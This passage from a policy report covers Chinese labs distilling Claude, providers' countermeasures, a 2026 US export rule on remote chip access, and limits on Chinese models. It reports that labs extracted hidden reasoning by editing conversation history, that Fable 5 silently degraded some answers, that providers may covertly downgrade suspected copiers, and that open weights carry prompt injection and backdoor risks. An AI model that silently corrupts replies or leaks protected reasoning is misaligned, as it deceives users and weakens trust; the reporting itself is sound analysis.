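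Even among those six, the tool may have identified the wrong substitute. Two services' versions of GPT-5 resembled an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, nearly as large, scored 3 per cent on that test. The two services may have been using a model other than GPT-5, but probably not one that small.

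The largest drop in quality occurred without any apparent substitution of another model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched every time. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The nearly identical scores could also mean that all three had the same supplier, or that the test hit the same technical fault at each. The study's evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

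In the study, price did not predict quality, and one service charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study did not test Claude, so the evidence that resellers sell a degraded version of Claude still consists mostly of customers' complaints that it seems "dumbed-down".

### Defences and their costs

Behavioural detection is the least intrusive defence because providers already keep the necessary records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that providers should look for, according to the September advisory. These include uninterrupted use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. But a small company that leaves AI agents working overnight would also show the first two signs. If a provider responds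 by tightening usage limits, it will restrict that company even though the company has done nothing wrong.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, so Anthropic tries to link them to an organisation and ban them together. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Anthropic also makes the answers less useful for training. It now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, which it returns to API customers only in encrypted form. Some laboratories had tricked Claude into revealing the hidden text by altering earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule to prevent this. On recent models, the API refuses a request if the customer has changed the conversation before a piece of encrypted reasoning. The rule first applied to API accounts created from 31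 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Honest developers edit conversations too, for instance to shorten them or give the model a new tool halfway through. They now have to adapt their software or let the API discard the old reasoning, which can use many more output tokens. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for customers to see why Claude reached a wrong answer.

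Providers can also give suspected copiers worse answers. The advisory recommends varying the responses, limiting the depth of reasoning or switching the user to a weaker model, without telling them. The secrecy avoids alerting a laboratory that it needs new accounts. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying then pays for one model, gets a worse one and does not know to complain, like a cheated customer of a shadow API.

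Anthropic had already faced objections to hidden restrictions. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Fable 5 handled requests that looked like distillation as openly as it did blocked cybersecurity requests. But it also had invisible limits on some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch, and a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Researchers objected despite the small share of requests affected, because any researcher could have received a corrupted answer without knowing.

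Identity checks are the most direct defence. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It can demand verification when it detects signs of resale or use in an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail, so honest users who are asked must submit their ID or lose the service. Qian reports that some suppliers to the market evade these checks by recruiting people in poorer countries to verify accounts in person. Criminals could later reuse those people's faces and documents for financial fraud, so stricter checks can hurt people who have never used Claude.

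Anthropic reported in October that its safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. It estimates that its classifiers could block fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes, or up to 100,000 in every 100 million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for certain requests that its safeguards block. The reported reduction in data covers only what Anthropic can see on its platform, so it excludes data that a laboratory gets elsewhere. For example, when Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempts to copy the model's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because it thought their defences were weaker.

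### Government responses

The US government has so far mostly warned and advised. In a memo of 23 April, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to share information with developers, help them agree on good practice and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any.

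The Commerce Department raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to such theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Uren writes that in mid-June the administration had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

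The difficulties are legal as well as diplomatic. Distillation is not itself illegal, and an American company's terms of service are a contract that is hard to enforce against a laboratory in Beijing. Using stolen cards is a crime, but the reseller may have done that without the laboratory's involvement. Adding a company to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy chips and software, but would not clearly restrict its remote use of Claude, because under BIS's old opinions such use is not an export.

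Financial penalties could work better against a company with more to lose. In its June letter, Anthropic urged the government to "penalize bad behavior" and pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. DeepSeek would have less to fear unless it has similar American interests. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware.

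The pressure may be having some effect. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

### How much distillation explains

An official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The September advisory calls it the "critical core" of the companies' development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

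The scale of the campaigns gives some support to Washington's view. Alibaba is unlikely to have run 151 million exchanges in three months if the answers had been of little use. Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it also uses distillation to defend chip export controls, arguing that China's progress does not prove the controls ineffective because much of that progress was copied.

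If each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 useful tokens, which is only an assumption, Alibaba would have gained 151 billion tokens. A large model might learn from 15 trillion tokens in its main training, about 100 times as many. Distilled answers therefore cannot replace that stage, and the company still needs chips and skilled engineers to build a strong model before distilled answers can improve it much. But 151 billion tokens would be a very large amount for the later stages, when a developer teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools, which are the abilities the campaigns targeted.

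DeepSeek's early success is harder to explain this way. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February were less than 1 per cent of the total for the three companies. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, which had made a similar accusation a year earlier, but there is no comparable public count. The advisory is more convincing when it says that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out what it would have cost to produce the distilled data.

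Chinese laboratories also have legal sources of expert data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms have been selling them specialised training material. American developers can also draw on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among other models to generate early training data. This suggests that even developers with plenty of chips and talent distil whatever good models they can access.

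Judging by the evidence, distillation probably lets Chinese companies catch up faster and more cheaply on particular skills once an American model has demonstrated them, but it does not account for the underlying models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If the safeguards cut the available data by 90 per cent or more, and distillation is the core of Chinese development, the next Chinese models should fall further behind on coding and reasoning. If the gap stays the same, that could mean either that distillation mattered less than Washington thought or that the laboratories found enough data in purchased logs or at another American company. Outsiders would struggle to tell which.

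## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers still needs powerful chips, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. For most of that time, a company that could not buy these chips could rent them in another country. To end this, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, while BIS was still collecting comments.

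### How the rental trade grew

In October 2023, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this rule did not expressly cover a company that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. BIS's 2009 opinion had treated that kind of sale as a service outside the EAR. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to receive Nvidia servers, but it could apparently rent identical servers from a Malaysian company.

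Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the January 2025 rule, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

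Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, described two projects on the same street just across the border from Singapore. YTL Power had announced one with Nvidia and the other with GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator. Goodrich thought this raised red flags. The projects' proximity does not prove that GDS's customers used the Nvidia chips.

Megaspeed's arrangement caused the most trouble in Washington. The Singapore company operates data centres in Malaysia and spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). It rents computing power to Chinese companies, and US officials also suspect it of diverting chips into China, which Megaspeed denies. Diversion would plainly break export law, whereas the rentals were at worst in a grey area. Global News' *Trump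 administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

Nobody has published a firm figure for the size of the trade. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow to be exported to China. If DePue is right, the four companies could have rented the chips legally, used smuggled ones, or both.

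### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal when President Biden left office, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. Under the proposal, officials would have learned who was renting, but the proposal itself would not have required anyone to refuse a Chinese customer. It also covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian company with its own Nvidia chips would have had no obligations under it.

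In May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule, it also issued a policy statement about cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese firms. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat such work as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, and warned that a foreign company doing it might be added to the Entity List. A supplier who investigated the red flag and found that the model was an ordinary commercial chatbot could still go ahead.

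A year later, exporters were unsure whether Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still needed licences, because BIS had decided not to enforce the January 2025 rule. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed they did, even when the subsidiary operated outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. But BIS (2026) added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. The guidance covered Chinese companies that received chips but did not settle the position of those that rented them.

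Congress was considering a bill that dealt directly with chip rental. Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to technology used over a network. He told the House that physical controls did not cover such use, so China could reach American technology "through the cloud". The House passed the bill, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

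BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

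### What needs a licence

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these items needs a licence if they know the items are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for restricted-country companies. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. BIS will decide applications case by case, and none of the EAR's standing exceptions apply unless BIS decides otherwise.

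Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to serve Norwegian hospitals and banks. The supplier needs no licence under this section. A year later, the operator rents 800 of them to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips have not moved and the operator still owns them, but BIS treats the change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. The operator needs a licence before the rental begins, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in exporting them from the United States.

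The control does not depend on nationality. A Chinese engineer working for a Norwegian bank can use all 2,000 chips. The Singapore subsidiary is covered even if all its employees are Norwegian, much as it would be under Anthropic's ownership rule.

The operator's nationality makes no difference either. Before BIS released the rule, The Information reported that it would exempt US-operated data centres that blocked users in embargoed countries. The published section 744.24 contains no such exception, as WilmerHale points out, so an American cloud company in Norway needs the same licence as a Norwegian one.

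The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported and an in-country transfer can only take place abroad. By its terms, the rule does not stop a Chinese-owned company from renting 10,000 chips in Texas. The American provider would still have to consider the May 2025 warning about military use.

The only exemption by type of use is for computing power used only to run a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Any system that generates text, images, software or other content is not exempt. The supplier must report the customer's name, the computing power and the checks it has made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS's explanation of the rule conflicts with this exemption, because it suggests that operators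 serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

### Working out the threshold

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. One site that rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but two linked sites with 400 each exceed it with about 12.7 million.

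Newer hardware reaches the threshold with far fewer units, as calculations in National Law Review show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks can fit in a small room. The January 2025 rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure. However, the earlier figure covered chips delivered to a customer, while the new one covers computing power supplied to restricted-country companies.

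TPP measures computing speed, not how long the chips are rented. Read literally, the definition puts a company that rents 800 H100s for one afternoon over the threshold and a company that rents 700 for three years under it, even though the second does far more computing. An operator that shares its chips among customers from minute to minute will also have to decide how many chips each customer counts as having access to.

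Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes two sites as linked if physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Most large cloud companies design their data centres to do these things. Two sites that share only an owner may not count as linked, so an operator with 400 rented H100s at each could have good reason to keep the sites unconnected.

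The law firm also finds it unclear whether an operator must add separate customers together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, neither reaches 12 million alone, but together they do. The wording refers to access for "companies", plural, which gives BIS some basis for combining them. A cautious operator would combine them until BIS clarifies the point.

### BIS's reading of its 2023 rule

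BIS also used the new rule to reinterpret the old one, which is now section 744.23(a)(3). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS wrote that the phrase "for an entity" had always covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted-country company. That includes chips for a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power.

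The old test depends on a customer's share of the data centre and the new one on how much computing power restricted-country companies get. They can give opposite results, as these examples with H100s show:

| Data centre outside the US | Rented to a Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips | 400 | 20% | 6.3 million | Neither |
| 1,000 chips | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | 2023 rule |
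| 10,000 chips | 800 | 8% | 12.7 million | 2026 rule |
| 1,500 chips | 1,000 | 67% | 15.8 million | Both |

The second data centre could have a serious problem even though it is under the new threshold. On BIS's reading, its supplier may have broken the law in 2024 by selling it chips to serve mostly Chinese customers. BIS advises companies in this position to report their own violation through a voluntary self-disclosure. Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer first.

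A company probably could not have known about this reading in 2024. BIS had publicly advised that selling computing power was a service, and as late as May 2026 it told bona fide operators, in its guidance on subsidiaries, that they could carry on. A defender of BIS could reasonably argue that the word "for" naturally covers chips bought to serve one particular customer, such as those in a building put up for ByteDance. The argument is weaker for an operator whose Chinese customers happened to grow from 45 to 55 per cent of its business, and BIS would have to explain when the violation occurred.

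### Customers' customers and API access

The new control also covers data centres that serve restricted-country companies indirectly. According to BIS, the word "for" in section 744.24 covers cases where a data centre's customer is from outside the restricted countries but trains AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or is "providing SI models" to it. SI stands for super intelligence, the US administration's name for AI since September 2026.

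The rule is clearer about training a model than about "providing" one. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese retailer, the Norwegian data centre needs a licence even though it has never dealt with the retailer. "Providing" a model could mean only handing over the finished weights, or it could also include selling API access without transferring them.

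Suppose a London company rents 2,000 H100s in Norway to run its chatbot and sells API access to thousands of businesses, including a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Vietnam. In ordinary business language, the London company provides that customer with a model. The customer also gets work done on chips it could not buy. The recommender exemption would hardly be necessary unless the rule covered chips used to run models as well as chips used to train them.

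The case against reading the rule to cover API access is that the regulation itself is about access to computing power. An API customer controls the chips only by sending prompts, and cannot use them to train its own model. The recommender exemption most naturally describes a Chinese company that rents chips to run its own online shop, so it does not settle whether the rule applies when someone else runs the model. BIS also chose not to restrict API access in January 2025, and would probably have clearly announced a change in that position.

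Even if API access counts, BIS would have to decide how much computing power the customer receives. All 2,000 chips total 31.7 million TPP, far above the threshold. If the furniture maker's prompts occupy two of them, its share is about 32,000 TPP. Counting only the share makes more sense, because otherwise any large AI service abroad would need a license if it had even one Chinese-owned customer.

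On that basis the rule would do little to limit distillation. Anthropic attributed about 1.6 million exchanges a day to Alibaba between May and July. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens and each H100 generated 100 tokens a second, a deliberately low estimate, the campaign would have occupied about 185 H100s. Their combined TPP would be 2.9 million, about a quarter of the threshold.

The wording therefore allows API access to count as supplying computing power, but few individual customers would use enough of it to matter. The risk is greater for a service with many Chinese-owned customers, if BIS adds their use together. OpenAI is an example, because its published rule does not exclude Chinese-owned firms in supported countries. A developer such as OpenAI could avoid the question by serving these customers from data centres in the United States, where section 744.24 does not apply, which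 seems an odd result for an export control.

### Checks, notices and deadlines

A chip supplier must now find out who uses the data centres it supplies. BIS expects the supplier to obtain details of each data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them, and to be able to produce those details on request. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that promises its clients confidentiality may have to break that promise to get more chips.

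These checks cover more companies than the licence requirement does. The Singapore firm in the example has a 45 per cent Chinese stake, but a Singaporean family controls it, so its ultimate parent is probably not Chinese and renting to it should not need a licence. The data centre operator still has to find the stake, judge who controls the firm and keep a record of how it decided.

Suppliers who ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that it will need a licence if it later provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). They must keep a record of this notice, which would make it hard for the recipient to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement. BIS can also impose the licence requirement on particular companies through an "is-informed" letter.

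Foreign manufacturers cannot avoid the control by putting American chips into their own servers. The EAR normally do not cover foreign products with only a small share of US content, but this exception does not apply if the manufacturer knows that the server will be used for a prohibited purpose.

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies may continue without a licence for 90 days, until 17 February 2027. To continue after that, it must have obtained a licence by then. Applying by that date is not enough, and BIS has not promised to decide on applications in time. This passage of the rule does not define "significant volume", but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) takes it to mean the same 12 million TPP.

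### Licences for five countries

A second control covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Most shipments of advanced AI chips or servers to or within these countries now need a licence, regardless of the quantity or who will use them. If a hospital in Kuala Lumpur buys one eight-chip server for its own research, its supplier must apply for a licence.

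Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the US and the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without applying for a licence under this control, while a Malaysian competitor would have to get one first. Both would need a licence under section 744.24 to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

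The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Before the rule came out, The Information had expected the list to include Norway and South Africa. Holland & Knight also describes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Other law firms' summaries do not mention this requirement.

The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. It gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled, and requires a licence for certain chips whose designer the US has not approved or authorised. This can hurt designers with no ties to China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised designers, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

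### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. New shipments are easy to control under the Act because BIS has long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with them. It could require a licence to send chips to a data centre, just as it does for a missile factory.

Chips already abroad are a harder legal case. WilmerHale's lawyers write that BIS appears to be expanding its authority to cover a service that non-US companies provide, and that the statute may not support every part of the rule. BIS answers that a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. On this view, a chip has a new end use if it ran a hospital's software last year and trains a Chinese company's model this year.

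But the operator is still renting out the same chip in the same building. If renting transfers no item to the customer, as BIS wrote in 2009, the operator could argue that it remains the end user no matter who logs in. BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens the agency's case.

The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. A data centre that rented chips to a Chinese company before 19 November and continues to do so has made no new export, and the end use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift. Operators that go without one face the prospect of "future export restrictions", which may be enough to make them comply whatever a court would decide. An operator in Malaysia that expects to buy Nvidia's next three generations of chips is unlikely to risk its supply over a legal argument.

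### Likely ways round the rule

The simplest response to the rule is to rent less computing power. In 90 days, 757 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip, would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold for controlled weights in the January 2025 rule. A laboratory renting this many chips can therefore do useful work, but it cannot train a frontier model.

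A Chinese company could stay under the threshold by signing several small contracts with unconnected data centres. This works well for jobs that divide easily, such as answering customers' questions or generating training data. It works badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites could make them count as linked data centres. The threshold is therefore likely to obstruct the largest training runs more than Chinese companies' other uses of rented chips.

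Intermediaries are a harder problem because a Chinese company can rent through a reseller or a new firm with nominal owners, as Anthropic says distillers have done to get accounts. The supplier in California relies on what the data centre tells it, and the data centre relies on what its customer says. BIS's presumption of knowledge covers customers who refuse to answer, but is less effective against those who lie convincingly. A cluster of several hundred chips, which someone has to pay for every month, is at least easier to notice than a chatbot account.

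Some companies will turn to Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. BIS warned in May 2025 that using these chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" the EAR. This warning may deter data centre operators in Singapore more than those in Shenzhen. Switching to chips from other countries would help them less, because the EAR also cover many foreign-made AI chips that depend on American technology.

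### Costs to data centres, lenders and the five countries

It is too early to measure the rule's benefits or harms. At the start of December 2026 it had been in force for about two weeks, and the first deadline for existing customers was still more than two months away. Figures for the autumn would also be misleading, because Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure capacity abroad ahead of the rule, according to a 12 November Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. Any of those contracts that exceed the threshold will also need a licence.

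Data centres have to trace their customers' owners, measure how much computing power each group of companies uses, and rewrite contracts so that they can audit or cut off a customer. They could also lose business. If BIS refuses a licence, an operator that built capacity equal to 5,000 H100s mainly for Chinese clients may have to replace most of its income by 17 February while still repaying the loans it took out to buy the chips.

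Katten therefore also advises lenders to examine a borrower's export-control position before lending, and to add terms that treat a breach of the rules as a default. It suggests that offering documents for securities backed by data centres' income tell investors about the rule. A loan to a data centre in Germany could need the same review, because section 744.24 applies in every foreign country and the risk depends on the data centre's customers.

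Local operators in the five named countries face a burden that their American competitors largely avoid. They must wait for licences of uncertain duration, and BIS will consider how well their governments enforce export controls. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export-control status. Malaysia had begun to tighten its supervision before the rule appeared. Its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

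Nvidia had lobbied against restrictions on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised measures to protect China's interests. Neither has estimated the damage. American operators may not keep their advantage in the five countries for long, because Trump has talked about restricting the data centres that US companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

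## Limits on Chinese models according to where they run

The rule on rented chips restricts what Chinese companies can use to build models. Governments also restrict the finished models. Hosting location matters a great deal for these restrictions because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. A customer can use a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own app, through an American cloud company that has downloaded the weights, or on machines in her own office. The weights may be identical in all three cases, but the risks and the applicable laws differ.

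### What hosting removes and what it leaves

Users of a Chinese model are most exposed when they use the developer's own app or API. The House Select Committee on China reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was sending Americans' data to China. According to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025), this included chat histories, device details and the way a person types. DeepSeek can also change the model without notice, filter its answers or close an account.

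If an American or European cloud company runs the same weights, prompts don't have to go to China and the developer cannot cut off anyone's access. Customers depend instead on the cloud company and the government it answers to. Customers who run the model on their own machines depend on neither, but the largest models need expensive hardware. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

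| | Developer's app or API | US or European cloud | User's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to China | Yes | No, unless the host forwards them | No |
| Who can cut off the service | The developer or Beijing | The host or its government | Nobody from outside |
| Political bias from training | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Insecure code or hidden behaviour | Remains | Remains | Remains |

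Running a Chinese model locally does not remove its political bias, which is partly in the weights. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives the example of a locally hosted model denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. According to the article, CAISI has found that each new Chinese model aligns more closely with the Communist Party, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI also found, however, that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. A school or a search engine company would notice such bias, though a company that uses the model to sort invoices may never notice it.

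Insecure code is a problem for more businesses. Just Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20 in 100 programs normally had such a flaw, up to 30 would have one. This could be an unintended side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects, rather than sabotage.

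Just Security also describes Chinese models as unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that the model reads. This vulnerability varies by model. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available prompt injection attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it withstood CAISI's custom attacks for less time than closed American models did.

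The hardest risk to rule out is that a model behaves normally until a particular word or date triggers harmful behaviour. Downloading the weights does not help much, because people cannot read them. NVIDIA, which offers GLM-5.2 to its own customers, lists the model's training data as undisclosed. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such a change in behaviour. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this warning "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect.

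Users can limit the damage without settling that argument. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also accepts only secure file formats, which keep executable code out of the download, and checks each file's cryptographic hash. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but not what the developer trained the model to do.

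### DeepSeek and three privacy regulators

The first foreign restrictions on DeepSeek applied to its online service. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind it what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days later the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

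South Korea reached a settlement with DeepSeek instead. The company suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025 at the request of the country's privacy commission, but existing users could keep using it. The commission then found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data abroad without their consent, contrary to Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek had also sent the text of their prompts to a ByteDance affiliate. It stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

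Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China. The GDPR allows such transfers only if the data keeps a level of protection equivalent to Europe's, and DeepSeek had not convinced her that it did. The company ignored her request to fix this or withdraw the app, so on 27 June 2025 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review her report, but it did not compel them to remove the app.

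All three regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data. A firm in Berlin that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server sends nothing to China, so Kamp's objection would not apply to it. The firm would still have to follow the GDPR, as it would with any other software.

### Bans in government systems

Governments relied on security powers to keep DeepSeek off their own devices. This took little legal authority because employers can decide what software their staff use. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal systems in February 2025 through a mandatory direction under its protective security rules. In the United States, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks banned it in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The Commerce Department told its staff not to use it in March, and Congress restricted it in intelligence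 systems late that year. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) also reports restrictions by the Navy, New York, Tennessee and Virginia.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in 2026. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, it ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and to remove them from their systems. Most accounts date the order to 24 July, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the letter containing it to 26 June. DHS did not publish the order until 20 October.

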